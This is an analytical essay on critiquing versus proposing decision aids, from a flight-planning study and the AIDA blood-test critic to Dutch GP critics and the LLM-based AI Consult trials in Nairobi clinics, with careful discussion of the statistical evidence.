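Case 4 had no agreed right answer. A single storm near Dallas was moving slowly northeast across the path of a flight to New Orleans. Going north of the storm saved about 2% of the fuel and three minutes, but it broke the pilots' usual rule of passing upwind of a storm. The computer suggested the northern route. Seven pilots in the automatic group chose it, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference small enough to be chance. A third of all the pilots thought the safer southern route was worth the extra fuel. The researchers took this as a reason to let people build their own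 plans even when the computer offers one, because pilots can reasonably differ about how much delay to accept for more safety.

### How far the numbers go

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an earlier and longer report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states the main result more dramatically, saying that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor route. The counts were four pilots in one group of ten and one in the other. If the design made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 30% of the time. A study would need around 32 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 10% and 40%. The differences in Cases 1 and 2 are harder to attribute to chance, which alone would produce the pattern of routes in Case 1 less than 0.4% of the time and the pattern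 in Case 2 less than 4.4%.

The group repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan flights and follow their progress from the ground. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes the two experiments as identical apart from the participants. Smith and colleagues concluded from both groups that an early suggestion changes how people assess the situation as well as how they compare the options, and that a poor suggestion can strongly push them towards a poor decision.

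This makes it less likely that the result depends on some peculiarity of pilots. It is much weaker evidence that the result would hold for other storms or other kinds of computer error, because the dispatchers used the same program on the same cases, and only Case 3 contained a clearly bad suggestion. The cases also came in a fixed order, so everyone reached Case 3 after seeing two in which the computer's routes were sound. That may have made pilots more willing to accept the bad suggestion. The order is fairly realistic, though, because a program that airlines were willing to buy would usually be right.

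The choice between the versions depends heavily on how often the computer is wrong. Suppose every flight resembles either Case 2, where the suggestion prevented slower routes, or Case 3, where it encouraged a dangerous one. If both mistakes are equally bad, the automatic version produces fewer of them than sketching unless more than 57% of flights resemble Case 3. If flying between two severe storms is 100 times as bad as arriving eight minutes late, the threshold drops to about 1.3%. These figures are only illustrative because each group had just ten pilots, but they show why a design that gives better routes on most days could still be the wrong one to install.

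The pilots were enthusiastic about the program. One said of colleagues in airline operations, "You'd have to kill guys to get them off of it." This enthusiasm is not good evidence that the program was safe, because many of the pilots had chosen a route that they or the researchers considered poor.

Layton and colleagues thought "keep the person involved" was too simple a rule, since people make bad plans too, and they did not conclude that designers should abandon suggestions. They proposed, among other things, that the computer display its best route in each direction, such as north and south of the storm. Pilots would then have to look at the weather to choose between them, and might ask the same questions as those who sketched. The researchers also warned that pilots might fixate on the displayed routes and overlook a better one. They did not test this version, and Case 3 gives some reason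 to doubt it, because the pilots in the automatic group who ended up going east had often already compared an eastern route with a western one.

The researchers also proposed an alert for routes that pass too close to a developing storm, which would have turned the sketching version into a proper critic. The alert would have required knowledge the program lacked about how far to keep from a storm whose movement is uncertain. With that knowledge, the program could just as well have stopped suggesting the eastern route, which the researchers also proposed.

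### AIDA, a critic for blood tests

Smith's group did build a full critic for a different job, identifying the antibodies in a patient's blood. Antibodies are proteins that the immune system uses to recognize foreign material, and a technologist has to identify them before a transfusion because some attack donated blood. *Computers to aid blood typing*, which quotes Smith, puts the number of unusual antibodies at more than 400. Fewer than one person in ten has one, but if the technologist misses it or mistakes it for another, the patient may receive blood that triggers a rejection response.

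The technologist mixes a little of the patient's serum, the liquid part of the blood, with several kinds of test cells and watches which ones react. Each reaction, or lack of one, helps narrow down which antibodies the serum might contain. The task has many small steps, and a technologist who wrongly rules out an antibody early may not consider it again.

*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) describes a program that let technologists do this analysis themselves and commented on mistakes as they worked. AIDA could therefore flag a faulty step while the technologist still remembered the reasons for it. TraumaTIQ also commented on individual orders, but it had to infer the surgeon's goal, whereas AIDA's users all had the same goal and much of their reasoning was visible in the steps they took on the screen.

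The researchers gave four cases to two groups of medical technologists, one with the critic, AIDA, and one with no decision support. The group with AIDA misdiagnosed significantly less often. If the critic had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 200,000 repetitions of the experiment. This is strong evidence that AIDA reduced misdiagnoses, but it doesn't show by how much.

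AIDA's knowledge did not fully cover one of the four cases, which makes that case the nearest equivalent to the flight planner's Case 3. Technologists with the critic still tended to do better than those without it. Guerlain and colleagues call this a "trend", meaning that the difference favored the critic but was not large enough to rule out chance. The result is good evidence that AIDA did not mislead people as badly as the flight planner seems to have done. If it had, the group using it would probably have done worse than the other group. But the result is not strong evidence that a critic helps when its knowledge is incomplete.

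The researchers' explanation is that people who do the task themselves already understand the case and can use that understanding to judge the computer's comments. A technologist who has just ruled out an antibody for a particular reason can compare that reason with the computer's objection, while someone given a finished answer has to reconstruct the reasoning first. This resembles the explanation for why the pilots who sketched in Case 1 were more careful. It is plausible in both cases, but neither experiment separated this effect from other possible causes. AIDA's users both did the work and got feedback on it, so the benefit could have come mostly from the feedback.

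The AIDA experiment also cannot show whether critiquing is better than proposing. Its control group had no computer advice, so it shows only that a critic is better than no advice. A version of AIDA that proposed the answer might have reduced misdiagnoses as much, or perhaps more, on the three cases its knowledge fully covered, since a technologist could accept the right answer without finding it. But it might have done worse than the critic on the remaining case. Comparing AIDA's result with the flight planner's does not settle the question, because the two studies differ in the task, the participants and the kind of computer error as well as in the design.

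A smaller study by the same group compared the two approaches more directly. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1996) ran a pilot study with 32 certified technologists, reported in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*. One version of the system completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked it to. The other critiqued the technologists' work as they did the analysis themselves. The first version led to 29% more errors.

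This is the closest the group's work comes to testing the two designs on the same task, and it favours critiquing. But a computer that does part of a job on request is more like the on-request flight planner than a true proposing design, and an automatic answer might have done better or worse. The difference is also modest for a study of this size. If the errors were independent and the two versions were used equally, the technologists would have had to make about 240 errors in total, more than seven each, for a 29% gap to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Errors by the same person tend to be correlated, so the number needed would be higher.

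### Incomplete knowledge in each design

In both the AIDA result and the flight planner's Case 3, the computer lacked some of the knowledge it needed, but the effect of such a gap depends on the design. A system that proposes a plan has to produce all of it, so a gap anywhere in its knowledge can spoil the plan. The flight planner had no rule about uncertain forecasts, but it still drew a complete route between the storms, and that route looked just like the sound ones in the earlier cases.

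A critic that checks individual steps can fail by giving no warning, as when it has no rule about a rare antibody, but it can still catch an ordinary slip elsewhere in the same analysis. This may be why AIDA's users seemed to do no worse on the difficult case. However, a technologist could mistake the lack of a warning for approval, and that risk grows as people get used to the critic being right. A single experiment with four cases is unlikely to reveal this effect.

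A critic that compares the person's plan with its own does not have this advantage. Such a critic, added to the sketching version of the flight planner with the automatic version's limits of no turbulence and no rain, would have accepted the dangerous eastern route in Case 3 because that was its own plan. If a pilot chose the better western route, it would have objected, correctly citing the moderate turbulence near the end. The same turbulence led several pilots in the automatic group to give up that route. Having planned first, a pilot might have been better prepared to reject the objection, but he would have needed to recognize that the forecast was the weak point, and the critic's comment would have drawn his attention to the turbulence instead.

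## Critics built into Dutch general practice

Unlike AIDA, most early medical critics needed somebody to type in the doctor's plan as well as the patient's details. Some Dutch general practitioners (GPs) were already typing this information for their own purposes. In the late 1980s they replaced their paper notes with ELIAS, an electronic record system that soon had over 200 sites. A group at Erasmus University in Rotterdam then built a critic that read these records without asking the doctor any questions.

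### What HyperCritic could infer from a record

The program, HyperCritic, commented on the treatment of high blood pressure. *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* (van der Lei, 1991) explains that it first worked out what the GP had done at each visit, such as starting a drug, continuing it or replacing it with another. For each action, it then looked for reasons in the record against it, tests the GP should have done beforehand, routine monitoring the GP should be doing now, and side effects. HyperCritic was an analytical critic because it did not work out a treatment of its own.

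In one record, a GP doubled a patient's dose of the blood pressure drug captopril and added a combined diuretic on the same day. HyperCritic criticized the combination and recommended a potassium test. It needed only the codes in the record to produce both comments.

Patient records often did not show why a doctor had done something. A GP might prescribe a beta-blocker to an anxious patient with high blood pressure for either condition or both. If the GP wrote down the reason at all, it was usually as free text, which HyperCritic could not interpret. TraumaTIQ had tried to guess the doctor's goal, which led to its mistaken objections to the stomach tube. Van der Lei was more cautious, and HyperCritic never called a test unnecessary just because it could find no reason for it in the record. This avoids many false objections but also lets needless tests pass.

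Human reviewers can also misunderstand what a GP is trying to do. In an earlier study, van der Lei's group asked a specialist to comment on the records of five patients, then asked the patients' own GP to judge the 48 comments. The GP found more than half of them relevant, and dismissed others mainly because the specialist had misunderstood the GP's intentions. Three other GPs judged the same comments. When they dismissed one, it was mostly because they disagreed with the advice, would have adapted it to their own practice, or thought it made no difference to the decision.

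The three outsiders knew no more about the GP's intentions than the specialist did, so they could hardly have spotted a misunderstanding. A panel of outside experts, like the one used in HyperCritic's main evaluation, will therefore tend to undercount a critic's false objections.

### HyperCritic against eight doctors

Van der Lei chose 20 patients at random from 183 eligible ones, with records covering 243 visits. Two hospital specialists, six GPs and HyperCritic reviewed all the records. The eight doctors then judged whether each comment was correct, without knowing that some came only from a computer.

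The reviews produced 468 different comments, and at least six of the eight doctors judged 260 of them correct. HyperCritic made 118 of the 260 (45%) and missed 142. Eighty of the missed comments were about the diagnosis, which it was not designed to review. It did better on comments about treatment, making 72 of 121.

HyperCritic missed some other points because of gaps in its knowledge. One patient had recently had a severe blow to the head, which can raise blood pressure for a while. HyperCritic had a list of standard tests for a new patient but no general account of what can raise blood pressure, so it did not mention the injury. Its designers had also forgotten to include anything about monitoring patients who stop taking their drugs.

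HyperCritic made 169 comments. The panel accepted 118 and was divided on 41, while at most three doctors supported each of the other 10 (6%). That is a low rate of false objections, although the panel could not see the GPs' reasons.

Twenty of the accepted comments raised points that none of the eight doctors had made. For example, the patient on captopril had no recorded visit for five months after the change of drugs, though the GP should have checked its effect within six weeks. All eight doctors agreed once they saw the comment. This is good evidence that the program and the reviewers tended to miss different things.

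Van der Lei also scored each reviewer against the majority view, leaving out comments that were outside HyperCritic's domain or depended on free text. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a reviewer who cannot tell correct comments from incorrect ones. HyperCritic scored 0.62, and the doctors scored between 0.30 and 0.56. The comparison favors HyperCritic because it covers only material the program could handle.

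The doctors' low scores also reflect how little they agreed with one another. Overall agreement among the nine reviewers, including HyperCritic, was 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Van der Lei concluded that without accepted guidelines, a critic offers "just another personal opinion". A further panel of 14 GPs gave similar results. *Response of General-Practitioners to Computer-Generated Critiques of Hypertension Therapy* reports that they judged 16% of HyperCritic's comments erroneous or possibly erroneous, compared with 15% to 18% for the human reviewers.

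### AsthmaCritic in daily practice

HyperCritic was a research system that GPs did not use in their routine work, but its successor, AsthmaCritic, went into their surgeries. AsthmaCritic covered asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. It took most of its rules from the guidelines of the Dutch College of General Practitioners, and this partly addressed van der Lei's worry about personal opinions.

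Before building the system, the group tested whether a critic could work without asking questions. *AsthmaCritic* (Kuilboer, 2002) describes a simulation in which four doctors played the computer and commented on six patients' records. They could ask for missing information, and the patients' GPs then supplied what they had. The doctors left three quarters of their comments unchanged, which Kuilboer took as support for a critic that asks nothing. But about a quarter of the comments did change, which is a lot if each one is a possible false objection.

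AsthmaCritic ran at the end of a visit, after the GP had entered the notes. It looked for a diagnosis of asthma or COPD, or a prescription for a drug that treats them, and accepted whatever the GP had recorded. Kuilboer, van Wijk and colleagues tested it on 103,713 existing records in *Feasibility of AsthmaCritic, a decision-support system for asthma and COPD* (2002). It selected 8,784 of them, 46% because of a prescription. In those cases the program inferred the illness from the drug, so a GP who prescribed an inhaler for a stubborn cough could receive comments on asthma care.

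AsthmaCritic made 255,664 comments on these records, or 3.4 per visit. This figure is inflated because GPs could not respond to comments on old records and the same comment could recur at every visit. Some comments were open to dispute even when they applied the guidelines correctly. For example, the program commented whenever a patient had four courses of antibiotics in a year, though the GP may have had good reasons for prescribing them.

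In a 1998 trial around Delft, Kuilboer randomly assigned 32 practices, with 40 GPs, to use AsthmaCritic or carry on as usual, and compared the five months before its introduction with the five months after. The table gives the results for patients aged 12 to 39, the group in which the changes were clearest.

| Patients aged 12 to 39, over five months | Usual care: before | Usual care: after | AsthmaCritic: before | AsthmaCritic: after |
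|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts per patient | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.24 | 2.44 |
| Peak-flow measurements per 100 patients | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| Share of those measurements entered as codes | 20% | 16% | 26% | 66% |
| Cromoglycate prescriptions per 1,000 patients | 10.5 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 4.1 |

Peak flow is the speed at which a patient can breathe out, and a GP can measure it in the surgery. The number of measurements more than doubled with AsthmaCritic, although it was still low. It also rose significantly in children under 12, but not in patients over 40. Some of the increase may have come from GPs writing down measurements they had previously taken without recording. GPs did adapt their notes to the program during the trial, entering far more of their measurements as codes it could read.

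The evidence that AsthmaCritic changed treatment is weak. The revised guidelines discouraged or restricted four types of drug, but only prescriptions of cromoglycate, an older asthma drug, fell significantly, and only in one age group. There were 13 combinations of drug and age group with any prescriptions to compare. If AsthmaCritic had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one significant result could still be as high as 49%. GPs already prescribed these drugs so rarely that there was little room for improvement.

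These results cover only what doctors did, not whether patients breathed more easily or had fewer attacks. Kuilboer points out that five months was too short to study patients' health or to see whether the effect on doctors would fade.

### When doctors stop reading

There was already some reason to expect it to fade. The GPs opened only 32% of AsthmaCritic's feedback, and typically spent nine seconds on it. The analysis took about half a minute on their old computers, and they usually didn't wait for it. The comments also appeared when the patient had come about something else. Kuilboer mentions the annoyance of being told repeatedly that a patient is on twice the maximum dose when the doctor knows the patient needs it. The software could let doctors store such exceptions, but this might also suppress valid comments when the doctor is wrong.

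AsthmaCritic covered one group of diseases, whereas hospital prescribing systems check for many kinds of problem at once. Their users often develop *alert fatigue*, meaning they ignore warnings because too many have been unimportant or wrong. The recent review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that doctors override between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. One medical centre it describes had 48 alerts per admission, and a later review of those alerts classed 92% as clinically insignificant.

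Such figures are to be expected when errors are rare. In the earlier error model, where 20% of plans were flawed, two thirds of the critic's objections were right. If only 1% of prescriptions are flawed, the same critic makes 8 right objections and 99 false ones per 1,000 prescriptions, so only 7.5% of its objections are right. For two thirds to be right again, it would have to object to only 0.4% of sound prescriptions, down from 10%.

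A high override rate therefore does not prove fatigue. With these numbers, a doctor who judged every objection correctly would override 92.5% of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit. A doctor with that habit may dismiss the rare important warning along with the rest. Doctors who accepted 75% of the correct objections would fix 6 of the 10 flawed prescriptions, while doctors who accepted only 13% would fix one.

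Narrower alerts can do better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 4% otherwise. This looks more like judgement than fatigue, since a doctor might reasonably worry less about a drug the patient has already taken.

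Another remedy is to interrupt less often for minor problems. The alert thresholds in AI Consult, a more recent critic used in Nairobi clinics, have the same purpose. One hospital sorted its prescription alerts into three levels. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. The levels differed in the seriousness of the problems as well as the force of the alerts, so the gap does not measure the effect of force alone. But reminders made up 42% of the alerts and accounted for only 1.3% of the prescriptions stopped, so the hospital could have dropped them and still stopped nearly all the same prescriptions.

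### Do aids work better when they recommend something?

An influential review, *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas, 2005), seems at first to count against critiquing. It analysed 70 studies of decision aids, and the aids improved practice in 68% of them. Aids that recommended an action succeeded more often than those that only assessed the patient, by 35 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 58). In the review's example, the assessment is a message that a patient is at high risk of heart disease, and the recommendation adds that the doctor should start a beta-blocker.

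Whether an aid recommends an action or only reports a risk is separate from whether it critiques or proposes. A critic can recommend an action, as HyperCritic did with a potassium test, and an aid used before the doctor has a plan can report only a risk. The finding is a reason for a critic to include what the doctor should do about a fault, but it doesn't show whether the doctor should make a plan before seeing the machine's output.

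The review also supports critics like the Dutch ones, because it found that 75% of aids succeeded when they gave advice automatically and none did when doctors had to seek it out. Wording critiques more strongly changed little.

Both comparisons between types of aid compared one group of trials with another. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to aids with and without recommendations, so the successful aids may have differed in other ways, such as having an easier task. Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, add that the 2005 review tested 15 features when only 23 of its comparisons had found an aid unsuccessful. By their standards, it would have needed at least 230 studies to test that many features reliably. A 2009 review of prescribing aids, *Features predicting the success of computerized decision support for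 prescribing*, planned a similar analysis but abandoned it, partly because there were too few trials.

Roshanov and colleagues analysed 162 trials, tested fewer features at a time, and did not retest recommendations against assessments. Automatic advice no longer predicted success, and advice inside electronic records or ordering systems was less likely to succeed than advice given in other ways (odds ratio 0.37). They suggest alert fatigue as a possible reason. Trials run by an aid's own developers were much more likely to report a benefit, which is a reason for some caution about AsthmaCritic.

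Aids that critiqued doctors' orders by suggesting cancellations or changes had an odds ratio for success of 1.28 compared with other aids, with an interval from 0.55 to 3.00. This is the most direct evidence on critiquing in these reviews, and it is compatible with critics doing considerably better or considerably worse than other aids.

Requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding advice was the feature most strongly linked to success, and the 2005 review had also favoured it. Roshanov and colleagues put the odds ratio at 11, with a wide confidence interval of 2 to 64. The requirement would also give a critic some of the reasons that were missing from the Dutch records. But it takes doctors' time, and Roshanov and colleagues warn that it becomes dangerous if doctors accept bad advice to avoid explaining themselves.

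## AI Consult in Nairobi clinics

HyperCritic and AsthmaCritic could read only the coded parts of a record, and each covered a single area of medicine. A language model can also read free-text notes, so a critic built on one can comment on almost any illness and consider the reasons the doctor has written down. Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used such a critic, AI Consult, since 2024. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, practise under supervision for another year, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own.

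### Help on request

The first version of AI Consult responded only when a clinician clicked a button in the patient's record. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) describes its four options. One proposed a treatment plan for the diagnosis in the record, another critiqued the notes, and the other two gave a long or a short commentary on the whole case. Clinicians chose the short commentary 61% of the time and the treatment plan 23% of the time.

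Use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. It eventually reached about 60%, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Interviews with Penda's staff suggest it didn't go higher partly because clinicians often didn't ask for help with familiar cases, and some saved the tool for complex ones. Relying on clinicians to ask is a serious weakness in a critic, because people are unlikely to ask for help with an error they don't suspect. Clinicians also lost confidence when the tool recommended drugs that were not available in Kenya, or mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

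In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the long commentary, and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). Penda's own audit of 100 outputs had found none. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of a sample of 100 containing no harmful advice would be less than 1 in 3,000, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards.

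Clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice in 62% of the visits. The original notes raised a safety concern in 547 visits, and the tool helped remove or reduce the risk in 118 (22%). But harmful advice ended up in the final notes in 67 of 115 cases (58%). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice, which would mean they both under-relied and over-relied on the tool.

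The evidence of under-reliance is fairly good. Some of the 547 visits don't belong in the comparison because the tool gave no useful advice about the risk, but excluding them raises the 22% only to about 25%. The evidence of over-reliance is weaker. The researchers audited the 37 most serious cases of harmful advice and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the notes. In such a case, a clinician who kept to the original plan would seem to have adopted the harmful advice.

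### Checks in the background

In January 2025 Penda introduced a second version, which it describes as a *safety net*, meaning a critic that runs in the background and alerts the clinician only when it detects a likely error. Whenever the clinician leaves a key field (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication), the record system sends everything entered so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider, in less than three seconds on average.

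Green appears as a check mark. Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. This is a soft stop, meaning the clinician can override it.

Penda had first considered running the check only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or the pharmacy. Penda found in testing that this was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the next steps to the patient and was uncomfortable retracting them. TraumaTIQ could show an objection between an order and its execution, but in a clinic a plan becomes harder to change as soon as the patient has heard it. Even the new timing didn't help clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

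When checks run early, the model may review unfinished work. In testing, the system treated closing a red alert about one field as leaving the next field, even if the clinician was still typing there. That set off another check, which could produce another red alert. Penda changed the trigger to break this cycle.

Written instructions to the model set the thresholds for the three colours and give examples of each colour for each part of the visit. Penda's examples made missing vital signs a red alert because a clinician needs them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Penda thought the requests for more history were reasonable but more than its clinicians could realistically meet, so it relaxed the threshold. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that Penda stopped the tool from asking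 for children's blood pressure, which its clinics did not routinely measure.

To avoid alert fatigue, Penda set the thresholds largely by watching how clinicians reacted. It had no measured rate of missed errors or false objections to aim for. Korom and colleagues later compared the colours with physicians' ratings of the same visits. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last response about treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The colours were therefore informative about treatment, but by the physicians' standard the tool missed errors in about a third of the treatments it marked green. For the choice of tests, the colours did not indicate quality.

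### A mixed design

AI Consult mixes the two designs because it suggests an action as well as critiquing the clinician's plan. In one of Korom and colleagues' examples, a clinician prescribed a pill combining a steroid and a sedating antihistamine for a man with a cold. AI Consult flagged the prescription and suggested a non-sedating antihistamine if the patient needed one. The clinician switched to cetirizine, a drug of that kind, so part of the new plan came from the AI.

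Because the tool checks one field at a time, it can also comment before the clinician has planned the next step. In another example, a 16-year-old had strep throat, and the record did not yet contain a treatment. AI Consult gave the diagnosis a green check mark, and the message behind it recommended an antibiotic such as penicillin or amoxicillin. A clinician who opened that message got both a critique of the diagnosis and a proposed treatment. Penda's studies compare this mixture with no AI, so they cannot show whether critiquing works better than proposing.

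### The 2025 study

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The tool ran invisibly for the other half, so Penda could record the alerts they would have seen. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups in their paper add up to 39,579. Two swapped digits probably explain the difference, since OpenAI reports 20,859 visits for the group that Korom and colleagues list at 20,589.

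A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. By the panel's ratings, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than clinicians without it in March and April, the main period of the study. The paper's other figures imply that clinicians made diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

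The physician ratings used as the standard were not very reliable. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement like this tends to make a real difference between groups harder to detect rather than create a false one, so it is not a strong reason to doubt the improvement.

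A more important limitation is that the physicians saw only the records. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, which can make the same care look better. Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the records, and GPT-4.1 found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with the 13% found by the physicians. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write what a language model looks for. Still, the physicians found fewer inappropriate medications, which better notes alone would not easily explain.

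The share of visits with an initial red alert from AI Consult fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed at 45% to 50% among those who could not. Korom and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid mistakes before the tool flagged them. Part of the drop may also have come from clinicians learning to write notes that do not trigger an alert. These explanations overlap, since a clinician who starts measuring vital signs to avoid a red alert is also giving better care. The study did not test whether clinicians would keep these habits without the tool.

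The 13% reduction in treatment errors is the combined effect of AI Consult and a campaign to make clinicians use it. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts resolved few of them, and the final check was still red in 35% to 40% of their visits, about the same as for clinicians who saw no alerts. Treatment errors were only 4% lower with the alerts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, discussed successful cases in training sessions, and told clinicians how often they left an alert unresolved and how they compared with their colleagues. Among clinicians who could see the alerts, the share of visits with a red final check fell to 20%.

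Visits with AI Consult also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Eight days later, 3.8% of the AI Consult patients Penda reached were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and Penda had answers for fewer than 40% of visits.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. One patient who died was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician could not see the red alerts the tool was producing in the background. The other was an infant with low oxygen, for whom the tool recommended oxygen in alerts the clinician may never have seen. Penda's reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice caused harm, but found three in which the tool failed to prevent harm, including one where a pregnant patient received an unsafe drug.

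Of the study's 18 authors, ten worked for Penda, seven for OpenAI and one for Nairobi County. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who rated the visits. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these interests could have affected the results, but the study still needed an independent check.

### The randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, from Penda and other institutions in Kenya and Britain, tested almost the same tool from April to July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without it. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Two of the authors held stock options in Penda.

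The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and research assistants phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient had returned with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered harm from a missed diagnosis. Neither the research assistants nor the physicians knew which clinicians had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. These counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly unfavourable to the tool. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

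The paper does not explain why the two figures point in opposite directions. The most likely reason is that the two groups had different proportions of patients from each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw comparison will make AI Consult look worse than it is.

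The table uses the real patient numbers from these two clinics with invented failure rates.

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 3% of 1,088 patients | 4% of 401 patients |
| Pipeline | 0.75% of 90 patients | 1% of 585 patients |
| Both clinics together | 2.8% | 2.2% |

In this example, the tool prevents a quarter of failures at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool than without it. Adjustment mostly avoids this problem by comparing patients within the same clinic. Adjusting for the clinical officer may also have contributed, because it keeps one busy clinician with many failures from dominating the total.

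The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model fitted to little data. There were 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic and two per clinical officer. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but this agreement is limited evidence because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all clinics.

The paper's abstract states that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure", which is too strong because the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) overstates the benefit by reporting a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is a reduction in the adjusted odds, and the group with the tool had more failures.

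The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. With their allowance for differences between clinicians, they would have needed about 40,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they estimated. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000. He may have been referring to a trial measuring deaths and hospital admissions, for which the paper gives an estimate of more than 100,000 patients.

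Earlier experience with the tool may also have narrowed the difference. The trial used mostly the same clinics as the previous study and began four days after it ended. The first version of the tool had been available to everyone in 2024. Some clinicians in the group without AI Consult had probably used it and would still have benefited from anything they learned.

The physicians' ratings of the records were more encouraging. In a sample of 2,000 visits, clinicians with AI Consult had higher odds of a better rating for diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, interval 1.28 to 2.36) and treatment plan (1.71, interval 1.25 to 2.34). This agrees with the 2025 study, and the trial added no incentives to follow the tool's advice. But these ratings have the same weakness, because AI Consult also improved the notes they were based on.

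More specific measures showed no clear gain. Among patients with a fever, clinicians made the right decision about antibiotics in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial also found no clear improvement in malaria prescribing or high blood pressure treatment. These results don't support the better ratings, but most of the comparisons involved too few patients to contradict them.

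### How clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. For each, they judged the advice, whether the clinician had followed it, and whether the clinician's response was justified.

| Physicians' view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 |
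| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| **All alerts** | **195** | **573** | **232** |
| Response not justified | 15 | 487 | 214 |

The advice was at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 alerts (91.8%) and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42 (4.2%). Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The physicians considered 716 of the 1,000 responses (71.6%) unjustified.

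That last figure suggests a great deal of under-reliance, although clinicians had followed part of the advice in 487 of the 716 cases. A red alert often contains several recommendations. For example, when a clinician overlooked anaemia in a two-year-old, AI Consult recommended revising the diagnosis, looking for the cause and adding the anaemia to the treatment plan. A clinician who only revised the diagnosis would have partly followed this advice, but the child might still have gone home without treatment.

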